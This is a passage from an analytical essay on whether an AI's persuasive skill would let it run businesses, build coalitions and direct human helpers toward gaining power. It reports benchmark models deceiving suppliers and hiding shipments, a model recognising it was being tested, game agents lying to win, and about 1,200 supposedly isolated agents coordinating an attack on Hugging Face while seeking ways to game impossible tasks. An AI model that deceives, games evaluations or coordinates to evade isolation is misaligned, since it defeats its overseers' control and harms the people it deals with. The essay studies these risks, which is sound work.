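The leading model multiplied its $500 by 31. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the leading model's result, but it calculated this figure from about $206 a day for 302 days rather than having a person run the simulated machine. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Petersson's view that humans could hardly do better with the real machine, although an office refrigerator with a fixed set of customers may offer less room for a clever strategy.

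The models also have many chances to influence others in the simulation, and Andon Labs found that all three of the newer models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories to support its demands and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Such tactics didn't determine which model made the most money. Opus 5.5 made the least of the three when each ran its own business, and less than the older Opus 5. When the three competed at the same location, GPT-6 Sol won three games out of four, and Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished within $200 of each other on average. Three models are far too few to measure how much manipulation adds to profits, but a model that tries hard to manipulate its suppliers can evidently lose to one that is better at the rest of the business.

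In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, although, as Hong notes, it is one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, attributes the result to the model knowing it was in a test. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation calculates demand. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions, and it doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

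The low rank may therefore be poor evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run a real shop, where its suspicions would be wrong. Yet it had read a description of this very business, including how sales respond to price, and it still ended the year with less money than models with lower general scores. A model can know a situation very well from text and still draw an unhelpful conclusion about what to do.

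### A store and a café

Andon Labs has also given agents control of larger businesses with real customers. One agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's models and manages a store in an expensive part of San Francisco. Another, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm that opened in April 2026, when Mona ran on Google's Gemini. The agents hire staff, decide what to buy and set prices, while people serve the customers and do the physical work.

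The store's figures come from Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German article from September 2026 that draws on a *Der Spiegel* report. PBS and Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, give the café's early results. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, describes the café's trade in November.

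| | Store in San Francisco | Café in Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Money left | About $62,000 after four months | Less than $5,000 after about a month |
| Sales | About $25,000, from 800 products | More than $5,700 in about the first month |
| Later trade | | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days |
| Cost of running the AI | About $26,000 | On many days, as much as that day's revenue or more |

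The store spent more on AI than it took from customers. If its revenue went back into the account and the AI bills came out of it, total spending was about $63,000, and AI made up about two-fifths of that. Even if the AI had been free, the account would have fallen by about $12,000. The other $37,000 of spending also seems very little for stock, two full-time employees and four months' rent in San Francisco, so Andon Labs may have paid some of the costs separately, which would make the real loss larger.

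Thirteen days after the business started, Luna published *On Running a Real Business*, a sensible account that answers sceptical comments on the forum Hacker News. Luna concedes that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI, and that curiosity won't sustain a three-year lease. It says a shop must also be good at choosing products, pricing them, dealing with suppliers and building a community, or it will fail fast. Luna mentions suppliers who stop replying and the difficulty of setting a price when an item's cost conflicts with the shop's image. It also reports that revenue is growing, but so does the revenue of most new shops in their first two weeks.

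The results only partly match this account. Schäfer describes a history of the atomic bomb on sale for $48, though the label below it gave the normal price as $25. Luna had first wanted no price labels, so that customers would have to ask it for each price over a telephone in the shop, but the employees overrode this to keep the business going. Much of the stock came from Amazon, where customers could presumably have bought it themselves. Over four months, the store sold six or seven products a day.

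Dealing with local people went better. Artists and small traders now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the store, which also holds craft evenings. An employee sends anyone interested to Luna, which negotiates the terms. This is only one shop, but the part that went comparatively well consists mainly of conversation. That supports the view that an AI's skill in chat indicates how well it would do at some steps in a longer chain of action, even if the skill doesn't carry over to pricing.

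At the café, Mona was much better at jobs with a clear end, similar to METR's tasks, than at daily ordering. Landymore reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But on some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

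Some orders suggest that the agent, Mona, had lost track of what kind of business it was running. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on an order for 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When told that nobody could cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes for the sandwiches kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

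A person who had never worked in a café might also order too much bread, but would look around the kitchen before buying the eggs and see that there was no stove. Mona had to rely on descriptions, and people are unlikely to mention a missing stove until someone needs to cook.

### Other explanations for the losses

These results would support the objection only if the losses came from the difficulty of acting through many steps, but the losses may have had another cause.

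The first office shop ran on a model that is now far out of date, and the second phase did much better with newer ones. But Anthropic also changed the tools and procedures over the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Vending-Bench 2 keeps the task the same, and there the newest model doesn't always end with the most money, as the results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 show. Lichtenberg reports Petersson's guess that AI can already take over a vending business, is two years away from something like Walmart and five from health care. Petersson runs a company in this field, so he has an interest in the answer, but his ordering fits the results so far, since his agents do best in the simplest business.

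Poor tools probably account for some of the worst purchases. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, told reporters that Mona forgets what it has ordered once the record falls outside its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. This would explain the repeated orders for supplies, and a better stock system could prevent them, as one seems to have done in Anthropic's office. The explanation is less convincing for the eggs, because Mona bought them in the first week.

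The cost of AI greatly affects the accounts, and it may change quickly. If the same work cost a tenth as much, the store's bill would fall from $26,000 to $2,600. Luna also has instructions to work proactively around the clock, and a human manager with those instructions and an hourly wage would be expensive too. The cost still has to be counted, because an AI that meant to accumulate money for itself would have to pay for its own computing or get someone else to, and on many days the café's sales don't cover that cost.

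According to Landymore, Hanna Petersson said that the café exists partly to find out what ethical questions arise when AI employs people. An owner who wanted profit might have picked a cheaper model, limited what it could buy without approval, or closed the café by the summer. Andon Labs learns from mistakes and gets publicity from them, so it has less reason to prevent them. But publicity should also bring in customers. An ordinary café doesn't get international press coverage in its first month, so fewer than ten purchases a day looks worse than it would without that coverage.

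New shops run by people also often lose money, especially in the first months, when they pay for equipment and opening stock. Nobody gave a human manager the same premises and the same $100,000 for comparison, so the loss alone proves very little. A bad location might explain why the café still had so few customers seven months after opening, but its setup costs can't.

The individual decisions are therefore better evidence than the accounts, because many human shopkeepers also fail, but few of them propose removing all the price labels. Those decisions count against the idea that a model that can explain a business can also run one, but they don't show that the number of steps was the problem. Most of the worst mistakes took a single step, such as choosing a price or placing an order, and they did damage because the agent didn't detect that anything was wrong.

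### Being given money and getting it

Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the budgets and premises for all these businesses, so the agents didn't have to persuade anyone to invest. The results are therefore better evidence about whether an AI can use resources than about whether it can acquire them.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* comes closer to testing the acquisition of resources. AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses listed, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a site called Santa Picked Up, had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 between them. The sums are small, and the businesses may not have had long to find customers, but none of the eight had made a profit and four had sold nothing.

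Finding customers is also the step that the persuasion experiments leave out, because the researchers paid for the audience, while a new business with no reputation has to find its own. An AI that already talks to millions of people every day would find customers much more easily if its developer let it sell to them.

Raising capital, by contrast, depends largely on persuading investors or donors. The AI that raised more than professional canvassers in the donation experiment was acquiring resources in this way, though only pence at a time and for a charity. Success in chat is thus better evidence that a model could raise money than that it could make a profit with it. Investors who put in substantial sums usually ask to see the accounts, so a model that kept losing money would find a second round harder to raise than the first. It could avoid this by finding new investors each time, as some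 human fraudsters do for years, or by persuading a competent person to manage the money.

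## Building and keeping coalitions

An AI can raise money from investors who each decide alone, but it needs a coalition when several parties with different aims have to act together, such as to pass a law or take over a company. Besides persuading each party, the AI then has to choose partners who are strong enough to help but won't take all the gains, make promises they can rely on, and ask for each commitment at the right time. Afterwards, it has to keep the group together when a member gets a better offer.

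### Five votes on a board

Suppose that all five members of a company's board oppose a merger, and an AI adviser talks to each of them in private. It has a 0.48 chance of winning over each member, and no member's decision affects another's. The chance that it wins at least three votes is

10 × 0.48³ × 0.52² + 5 × 0.48⁴ × 0.52 + 0.48⁵ ≈ 0.46.

The terms are the chances of winning exactly three, four and five votes. Their sum, 46 per cent, is the AI's chance of getting a majority, and the last term, about 2.5 per cent, is its chance of getting a unanimous vote. The AI is therefore almost as likely to win the board as to win a single member if the merger needs only a majority, but very unlikely to win it if every member has a veto.

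A more persuasive AI would do much better. If it had a 0.8 chance of winning over each member, it would get a majority 94 per cent of the time and a unanimous vote 33 per cent of the time. So where a simple majority of independent votes is enough, success at persuading individuals is good evidence that the AI would succeed with the group.

The 0.48 figure is only an illustration. We could learn little about persuading a company director from a success rate in a low-stakes survey conversation, because a director votes on the record, may lose her seat over the vote, and will hear from the merger's opponents before the meeting.

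Directors also talk to one another, so their decisions are not independent. If the other four always follow the chair, the chances of a majority and of a unanimous vote are both 48 per cent. But if each director, once convinced, refuses to declare support until two others have, the AI could convince all five in private and still get no votes. It would have to persuade somebody to go first, or collect promises that take effect only when enough directors have made them.

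Even a majority may not last. Suppose three supporters must all vote the same way at four quarterly meetings, and each has a 0.9 chance of staying loyal at each meeting. The chance that nobody defects is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. If the AI could raise each supporter's chance of staying loyal to 0.98 per meeting, the figure would be about 78 per cent. Persuading someone in a single conversation doesn't show that an AI could keep them loyal over several meetings, and the effects of the chat experiments had mostly faded within months.

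### Promises and the order of votes

Much of what allies tell each other is what economists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and bind nobody. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, who argue that cheap talk can influence outcomes even among perfectly rational agents. Two friends who have lost each other in a city can believe the message "I'll wait at the station", because neither would gain by lying. A rival's promise not to attack is harder to believe, because the rival could make the same promise while planning to attack.

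Partners with conflicting interests need a reason to trust each other's promises, such as a record of keeping promises or a penalty for breaking them. The chat experiments didn't test whether an AI can give partners such a reason, because the listeners didn't have to rely on the AI afterwards.

Someone can also win a vote without changing anybody's mind. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker distinguished rhetoric, the art of persuading people, from what he called "heresthetic", which is arranging the choices so that one wins. For example, the same board might have to choose between expanding the company, selling it and merging it with another, with these preferences:

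| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Expand | Sell | Merge |
| Two | Sell | Merge | Expand |
| One | Merge | Expand | Sell |

A five-member board prefers expansion to a sale by three votes to two, a sale to a merger by four to one, and a merger to expansion by three to two. A chair who wants the merger can first ask the board to choose between expansion and a sale. Expansion wins, and the chair then asks the board to choose between expansion and the merger. The merger wins, even though four of the five members prefer a sale.

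The two members who prefer expansion could stop this by voting for a sale in the first round, because a sale would then beat the merger. The chair's plan works only if they don't anticipate it.

The persuasion experiments gave the AI one listener and one question, so they couldn't measure skill at building coalitions. A language model might still be good at it. Finding the right order of votes is a short calculation once someone knows each member's preferences, and a chatbot can learn many of those by asking. But an AI that only advises doesn't set the agenda. It would first have to persuade the chair to use that order, and success in chat is some evidence that it could.

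### How Cicero won at Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests many of these abilities together. Seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for supply centres, the territories that support armies and fleets. The players start roughly equal and need allies to get ahead, but only one can win outright. In each round they negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player who has promised to help an ally can attack that ally instead.

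In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program in which a planner chose moves and a separate language model wrote messages to fit them. Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league, and journalists credited it with skill at negotiation and trickery.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim in 24 games, each with two to four humans and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, though its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Cicero also ended with more supply centres on average than humans who played the same power. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 and the humans averaged 1.0.

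To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their intended moves before negotiating, and recorded Cicero's intentions too. They counted an attempt as successful if a player's final orders included a suggested move that the player hadn't already planned. Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts on humans, compared with 21.1 per cent when humans tried to persuade one another. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player as humans did, which partly made up for its lower success rate.

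Distrust may explain part of the gap, because the players knew that a program was taking part and could usually identify it by the end of a game. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other humans. Yet the researchers' software detected broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5 per cent of humans' messages to one another. About half of the software's flags were wrong, so these rates are rough, but they don't suggest that Cicero deserved more distrust than the humans did.

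The humans told Cicero 273 deliberate lies and one another 45, about six times as many lies for just over twice as many messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they thought it didn't hold grudges. A good ally evidently has to do more than keep its promises, because other players must also expect it to keep them and expect to suffer if they break their own.

In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played one another. Three copies in each game could send messages, and the researchers varied whether these were ordinary messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. The best alternative to random messages gained a copy only 0.2 extra supply centres, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

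Cicero succeeded strategically without being a superior persuader. This supports the objection less than it first appears to, because the objection needs examples of an AI that persuades well but fails at the other steps, and Cicero is the reverse. One program also can't show whether strategic and persuasive ability usually go together. Cicero does show that an AI can win an alliance game mainly by choosing good moves, so weak persuasion wouldn't make an AI harmless.

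Others think Cicero's messages mattered more. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Zijlstra, one of Cicero's developers, observed that the program had learned to exploit features of the communication phase. The experiment with copies of Cicero could have missed this, because a trick that works on humans may not work on a copy.

Communication is also associated with success when only humans play. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 games between humans. Players tended to gain more supply centres in years when they discussed concrete moves (a correlation of 0.24) or built rapport (0.20). Eventual winners used more negotiating tactics than losers, even when both held the same number of centres. The correlations are modest, and good players may simply be more active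 in everything. Rapport wouldn't be much use to a player with a bad plan, and the strongest association was with discussing moves.

### A game that depends on negotiation

The importance of talking in a game depends partly on how difficult the rest of the game is. Diplomacy has a complicated map, which favours a strong planner. O'Neill and colleagues designed *Cooperate to Compete*, a simplified relative of the board game Risk, so that players would have less to calculate and more to discuss. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions, and sees only their own territories and the neighbouring ones. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can also send troops to one another. Agreements are not binding.

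Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and won 41.5 per cent of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent from the same starting positions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reference agents, drawn at random from six models of varying strength, won 22 per cent.

However, Gemini and the human players faced only AI opponents. Gemini's win rate shows that it was as good as the human players at beating AI systems, but not that it could hold together an alliance of humans, who might distrust it as Cicero's opponents did.

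O'Neill and colleagues then changed the reference agents' behaviour in a larger set of 162 games. An agent that could neither start nor receive negotiations won 12.3 per cent of its games, down from 22.2 per cent. The other three players could still make deals, so besides losing the chance to persuade them, the agent was the obvious target for any alliance they formed. Agents clearly benefited from being able to talk in this game, which supports the view that conversation is a fair sample of what coalitions require.

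Adding a sentence or two of advice to the prompt also made a large difference. The researchers had found that humans rarely promised troops to an opponent, while the models did so about six times as often per deal. Telling the agents to seek troops from others raised wins to 30.9 per cent, and telling them to propose deals in their own favour had the same effect. The models' earlier generosity resembles that of the AI shopkeeper that gave away tungsten cubes, and O'Neill and colleagues likewise see a conflict between being a helpful assistant and a competitor. But if a short instruction can correct much of this generosity, it is a poor reason to expect later models to be weak negotiators.

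Encouraging the agents to deceive also helped. They then won 32.7 per cent of their games and deceived someone in 83 per cent of their negotiations, up from 21 per cent. They still kept 62 per cent of their agreements, down from 71 per cent, so most of the deception didn't consist of breaking deals. Misleading a partner about one's aims may be safe in a game that ends after a few rounds, but in a business or a government the partner would have years to find out and could warn everyone else.

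### Language models as allies

Models that play Diplomacy without special training break many of their promises. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general-purpose models play the game and used another model to compare what four of them promised with what they did next. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent. All four mostly kept promises to stay out of someone's way, but broke between 60 and 78 per cent of promises to join an attack or support an ally's troops.

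Duffy and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that the models understand which promises would limit them most. Incompetence could also explain some of it, because a promise to stay neutral needs no action, whereas a promise of support needs a correctly written order. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the tested models' orders, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. Betrayal and error harm an ally in much the same way, but the distinction matters for predicting future models. Better tools could prevent the mistakes, while a more capable model might betray its allies more skilfully.

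Good relationships may also have held one model back. As its army grew, OpenAI's o3 stayed on better terms with the other powers than most models did. Duffy and colleagues suspected that this made it less likely to take their territory, so they ran the games again without negotiation. On a score that combined survival, territory and early victory, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation and 0.65 with it. With 20 games per model, the difference between those leads could be chance. But it fits a common problem with coalitions, which is that to win, a player must eventually turn on the allies it worked to keep.

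In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) studied a game, based on the television show *Survivor*, that punishes players who are bad at building and keeping coalitions. Seven models hold private conversations, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a finalist needs votes from players it helped to remove. Over 999 games with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, winning 68 of its 152 games, about three times as many as chance would give.

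In the sample game that Murphy prints, two players agreed in the first round not to vote against each other. By round three, another player was voting with them. A rival noticed that two of the three were using nearly identical phrases and accused them of coordinating. All three voted against the accuser, who left the game. When only these three remained, two of them voted out the other, who had made pacts with both. They defended this to the jury as loyalty to their principles, and one of the two won.

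Persuasion and coalition-building occur together in these few pages of text, which is the best kind of evidence against a sharp division between the two. Forming a bloc, explaining away a betrayal and asking the victim for a vote are all done by talking. However, Murphy points out that the stakes were low and the models received no reward for winning. The jurors also lost nothing by forgiving someone. A company founder whose partners have forced her out may be less willing to use her shares to support them.

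A coalition can also fail without any betrayal if its members are inconsistent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, call a division into groups stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone. They also describe a second kind of stability, in which no set of agents could leave together and all be better off. In 2,400 trials with models that are now old, agents reached the first kind 41.8 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 73.2 per cent with a procedure that led them step by step through comparing their options.

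Guo and colleagues argue that consistent preferences matter more for stability than perfect judgment does. An agent that always makes the same slightly bad choice is predictable, but one that changes its answer whenever someone asks will keep destabilizing the group.

A stable arrangement isn't necessarily a useful coalition, though. In the paper's worked example, each agent in a pair gets 0.10, but only 0.02 if a third joins, because larger groups are harder to coordinate. By the same formula, each would get about 0.3 by working alone, so three agents with no allies would count as stable.

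### Copies and rivals

In all these games, at most one player could win. Agents with a common aim may find it much easier to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident that METR investigated in August 2026. OpenAI had been running agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board. About 700 joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

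The agents divided work, recruited helpers and developed signals for claiming a job or vetoing a plan. They shared what they learned, usually without asking for anything in return. Some gave up their own chance of completing a task to provide information to the others. When one agent that had promised to do this tried to delay, another pressed it to keep its word, and it apparently decided to go ahead. The investigators noticed no free-riding. However, coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and they couldn't tell how much of it helped.

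Within days, hundreds of agents had thus formed what looks like a large coalition. But many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they shared the goal of finding a general way to get a passing score. One agent's pass didn't prevent another's, so they had nothing to divide and little reason to betray one another. They were closer to a team than to a coalition of parties with conflicting interests.

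Similarity alone doesn't seem to produce such loyalty. Copies of Cicero persuaded one another in only 7 per cent of attempts, less often than they persuaded humans. In *Agent Island*, eliminated models from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than those from other companies. This preference was about twice as large for OpenAI's models, but other factors still decided most votes. By contrast, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate over several rounds in games where one player's gain needn't be another's loss, including a market in which competing firms choose how much to produce. The result depended on the prompt and the model, but it suggests that whether agents' interests conflict matters at least as much as whether the agents are alike.

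The difficulty of building and keeping coalitions may give less protection against a power-seeking AI that could run many copies of itself with the same aim. Such an AI might not need to bargain for programmers, analysts or negotiators, and it could avoid many of the problems with promises and defection. Its skill at persuading people would then be a poor guide to what it could organise. The copies would still depend on outsiders for things such as a vote, a permit or a bank's approval. Those outsiders would want something different and could refuse, and they may trust a large group of identical negotiators less than a single one.

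## Steps that need hands or legal standing

An AI can't carry a box or sign a lease in its own name, however many copies of itself it runs. Under the lever argument, it doesn't need to, because it can persuade people to do these things for it. The same idea appears in Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, written in the fourth century BC. The public speaker Gorgias tells Socrates that anyone who can persuade courts and assemblies will have the doctor and the trainer as his slaves, and that even the businessman will turn out to be making money for the speaker instead of for himself.

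### The speaker and the doctor

Gorgias supports his boast with examples. He says Athens built its docks and walls on the advice of the statesmen Themistocles and Pericles, not of builders. His brother was a doctor, and Gorgias claims to have often persuaded patients to take medicine or submit to surgery after the doctors had failed to.

But Gorgias supplied only the patient's consent. The doctor had chosen the medicine and could tell afterwards whether it had worked. Without the doctor, Gorgias might have persuaded the patient to swallow almost anything, but he wouldn't have known what to give. Socrates similarly says that a speaker is more convincing than a doctor about health only to people who know nothing about it.

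Another character, Polus, objects that speakers obviously have great power, since they can have people killed, banished or stripped of their property, just as tyrants can. Socrates answers that they have almost none, because power must be good for whoever has it, and speakers do only what seems best to them, without understanding what is good. This is an unusual definition of power, and by Carlsmith's definition Polus is right. But a more modest version of Socrates' answer is still useful, because an AI that persuades fifty people to build a factory to a faulty design won't get a working factory.

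To get a job done through someone else, an AI needs the person to be willing, the instructions to be right, and somebody to check the work. Its success at persuading people in chat is mainly evidence that it can make them willing.

Suppose that an AI's instructions for a job have a 0.3 chance of being right, and that a willing worker with the right instructions succeeds half the time. One worker then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the AI persuades five people to try separately, the overall chance rises to

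0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.29.

A thousand more workers could not raise it above 0.3, because they would all have the same instructions. To do better, the AI would have to work out from the failures what was wrong with its instructions, or recruit someone who already knew how to do the job.

Gorgias planned to recruit an expert, the doctor, rather than a passer-by. An AI that persuaded an expert to help would need much less knowledge of its own. It would still have to tell a good doctor from a bad one, but qualifications and references make that easier than practising medicine. The bigger difficulty may be that experts are in demand and are more likely than novices to realise what a job is for and refuse it.

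### What written instructions leave out

If an AI can recruit only people who lack the skill, it has to teach them. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi gave a reason to expect this to be difficult in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." For example, most people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but can't explain how.

Polanyi also worked out a rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. When the bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider steers along a curve towards that side, and

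curvature ∝ angle of unbalance / speed².

To correct the same tilt at twice the speed, a cyclist needs to steer a curve only a quarter as sharp. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and memorising it would not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi called the kind of know-how that cyclists rely on tacit.

The sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists, too, depend on know-how they can't get from written sources alone. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed attempts to copy a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Several groups had tried to build the laser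 using only written sources, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded. The successful laboratories had learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved from one laboratory to another.

The written accounts of the laser omitted, among other things, the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the electric charge, on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

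This was less of a barrier to learning from text than it may seem. Once someone has noticed that the wire matters, they can pass that on in a single sentence, and a model can learn it from the interview with Collins. Scientists also left out some details deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough to let anyone else repeat it.

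Some of the missing knowledge would have been harder to write down, because even the scientists with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third had filed them roughly into shape, and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. An AI that had learned only from the documents would probably have insisted on the precise shape too, since somebody had to try the rougher electrodes to find out that they worked.

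Even experts with good equipment can take years to reproduce a result. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western scientists didn't repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay. Collins and like-minded sociologists also held that exact replication is impossible, according to *Replication after Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2026). But someone who wants power doesn't need an exact copy. For example, a laser with banister-rail electrodes works as well as the original design.

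Collins's scientists were also worse off than someone with a chatbot, because they couldn't ask an article questions. A chatbot can look at a photograph of the apparatus and suggest what to try next. Consulting one is more like telephoning another laboratory, which did help in Collins's study, although the person on the telephone had built a laser and a chatbot has not.

### Willing novices in a laboratory

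Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice could make up for novices' lack of laboratory experience and help them acquire skills that might be dangerous. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no experience of practical biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The three core tasks, out of five, modelled the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

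The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with certain safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received technical help from a person, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The trial is especially relevant to Gorgias's boast because the participants were willing. The researchers paid them by the hour and offered a bonus for finishing the study, and participants attended 37 sessions on average. Yet only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

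The trial had so few successes that it could have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Its completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 stages of work that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about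 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain this pattern very well. Growing cells ought to depend on it heavily, because a novice has to keep everything sterile and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy, and people usually learn both from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully without AI, and AI seemed to help most with this task.

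The AI group had more trouble assembling pieces of DNA, partly because the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. So although people with AI requested their materials sooner, they were no more likely to request the right ones. The trouble came from these written instructions as well as from people's lab technique, and a better model could correct the instructions without any experience of laboratory work.

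Both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That fits the idea that people learn physical skills better from a demonstration than from a description, but an AI could also direct its recruits to useful videos.

The participants directed the work, and the AI only answered their questions. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. An AI with its own goal could insist on a photograph after every step and decide what to do next. But it would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which the researchers provided in the study, and combine tasks that they had kept separate.

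The models are also well out of date. Most participants got AI help from systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer of the errors that held people back, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. So the trial gives no reason to think that a novice with a late-2026 model would do equally badly. It does show that in mid-2025, an AI with dozens of willing helpers could still have got very little finished.

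### Hiring hands

An AI with money can pay people, so it may not need to persuade them. On the website RentAHuman.ai, AI agents can hire people to run errands and do other physical jobs. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that the site claims more than 500,000 registered people, but that humans also post jobs there.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the site's jobs and found that 99 had come through software connections. Even for those, a person may have told a program what to post. Finding a willing worker also doesn't guarantee that the job gets done. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 job picking something up from the post office attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. This is only one anecdote, but the job already had 30 volunteers, so more persuasive writing would have done little to help.

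The AI-run store in San Francisco provides better evidence. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes how its manager, Luna, found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone and paid them afterwards. Luna also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up shelves. It could delegate this work easily because painters already know how to paint and needed little more instruction than any shop owner would give them. Luna could also see the store through its security cameras.

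Luna had much more difficulty managing the store's employees. One was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the store sometimes stayed closed for hours. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna approved this employee's request to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were going to the shops, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store.

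Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes a colleague who said it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Human managers have unreliable employees too, but they can walk into the shop and ask why it's closed. Luna could send any number of messages, but for months they had no consequences. Its conversational skill was enough to recruit its staff but didn't give it authority over them.

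### Words that create facts

Luna needed legal standing rather than hands to dismiss the employee. The philosopher John Searle explained why with his account of declarations, which are utterances that make something true by presenting it as true. A chair can close a meeting by declaring it closed, an employer can end a job by saying "You're fired", and a board can fill a job by announcing an appointment.

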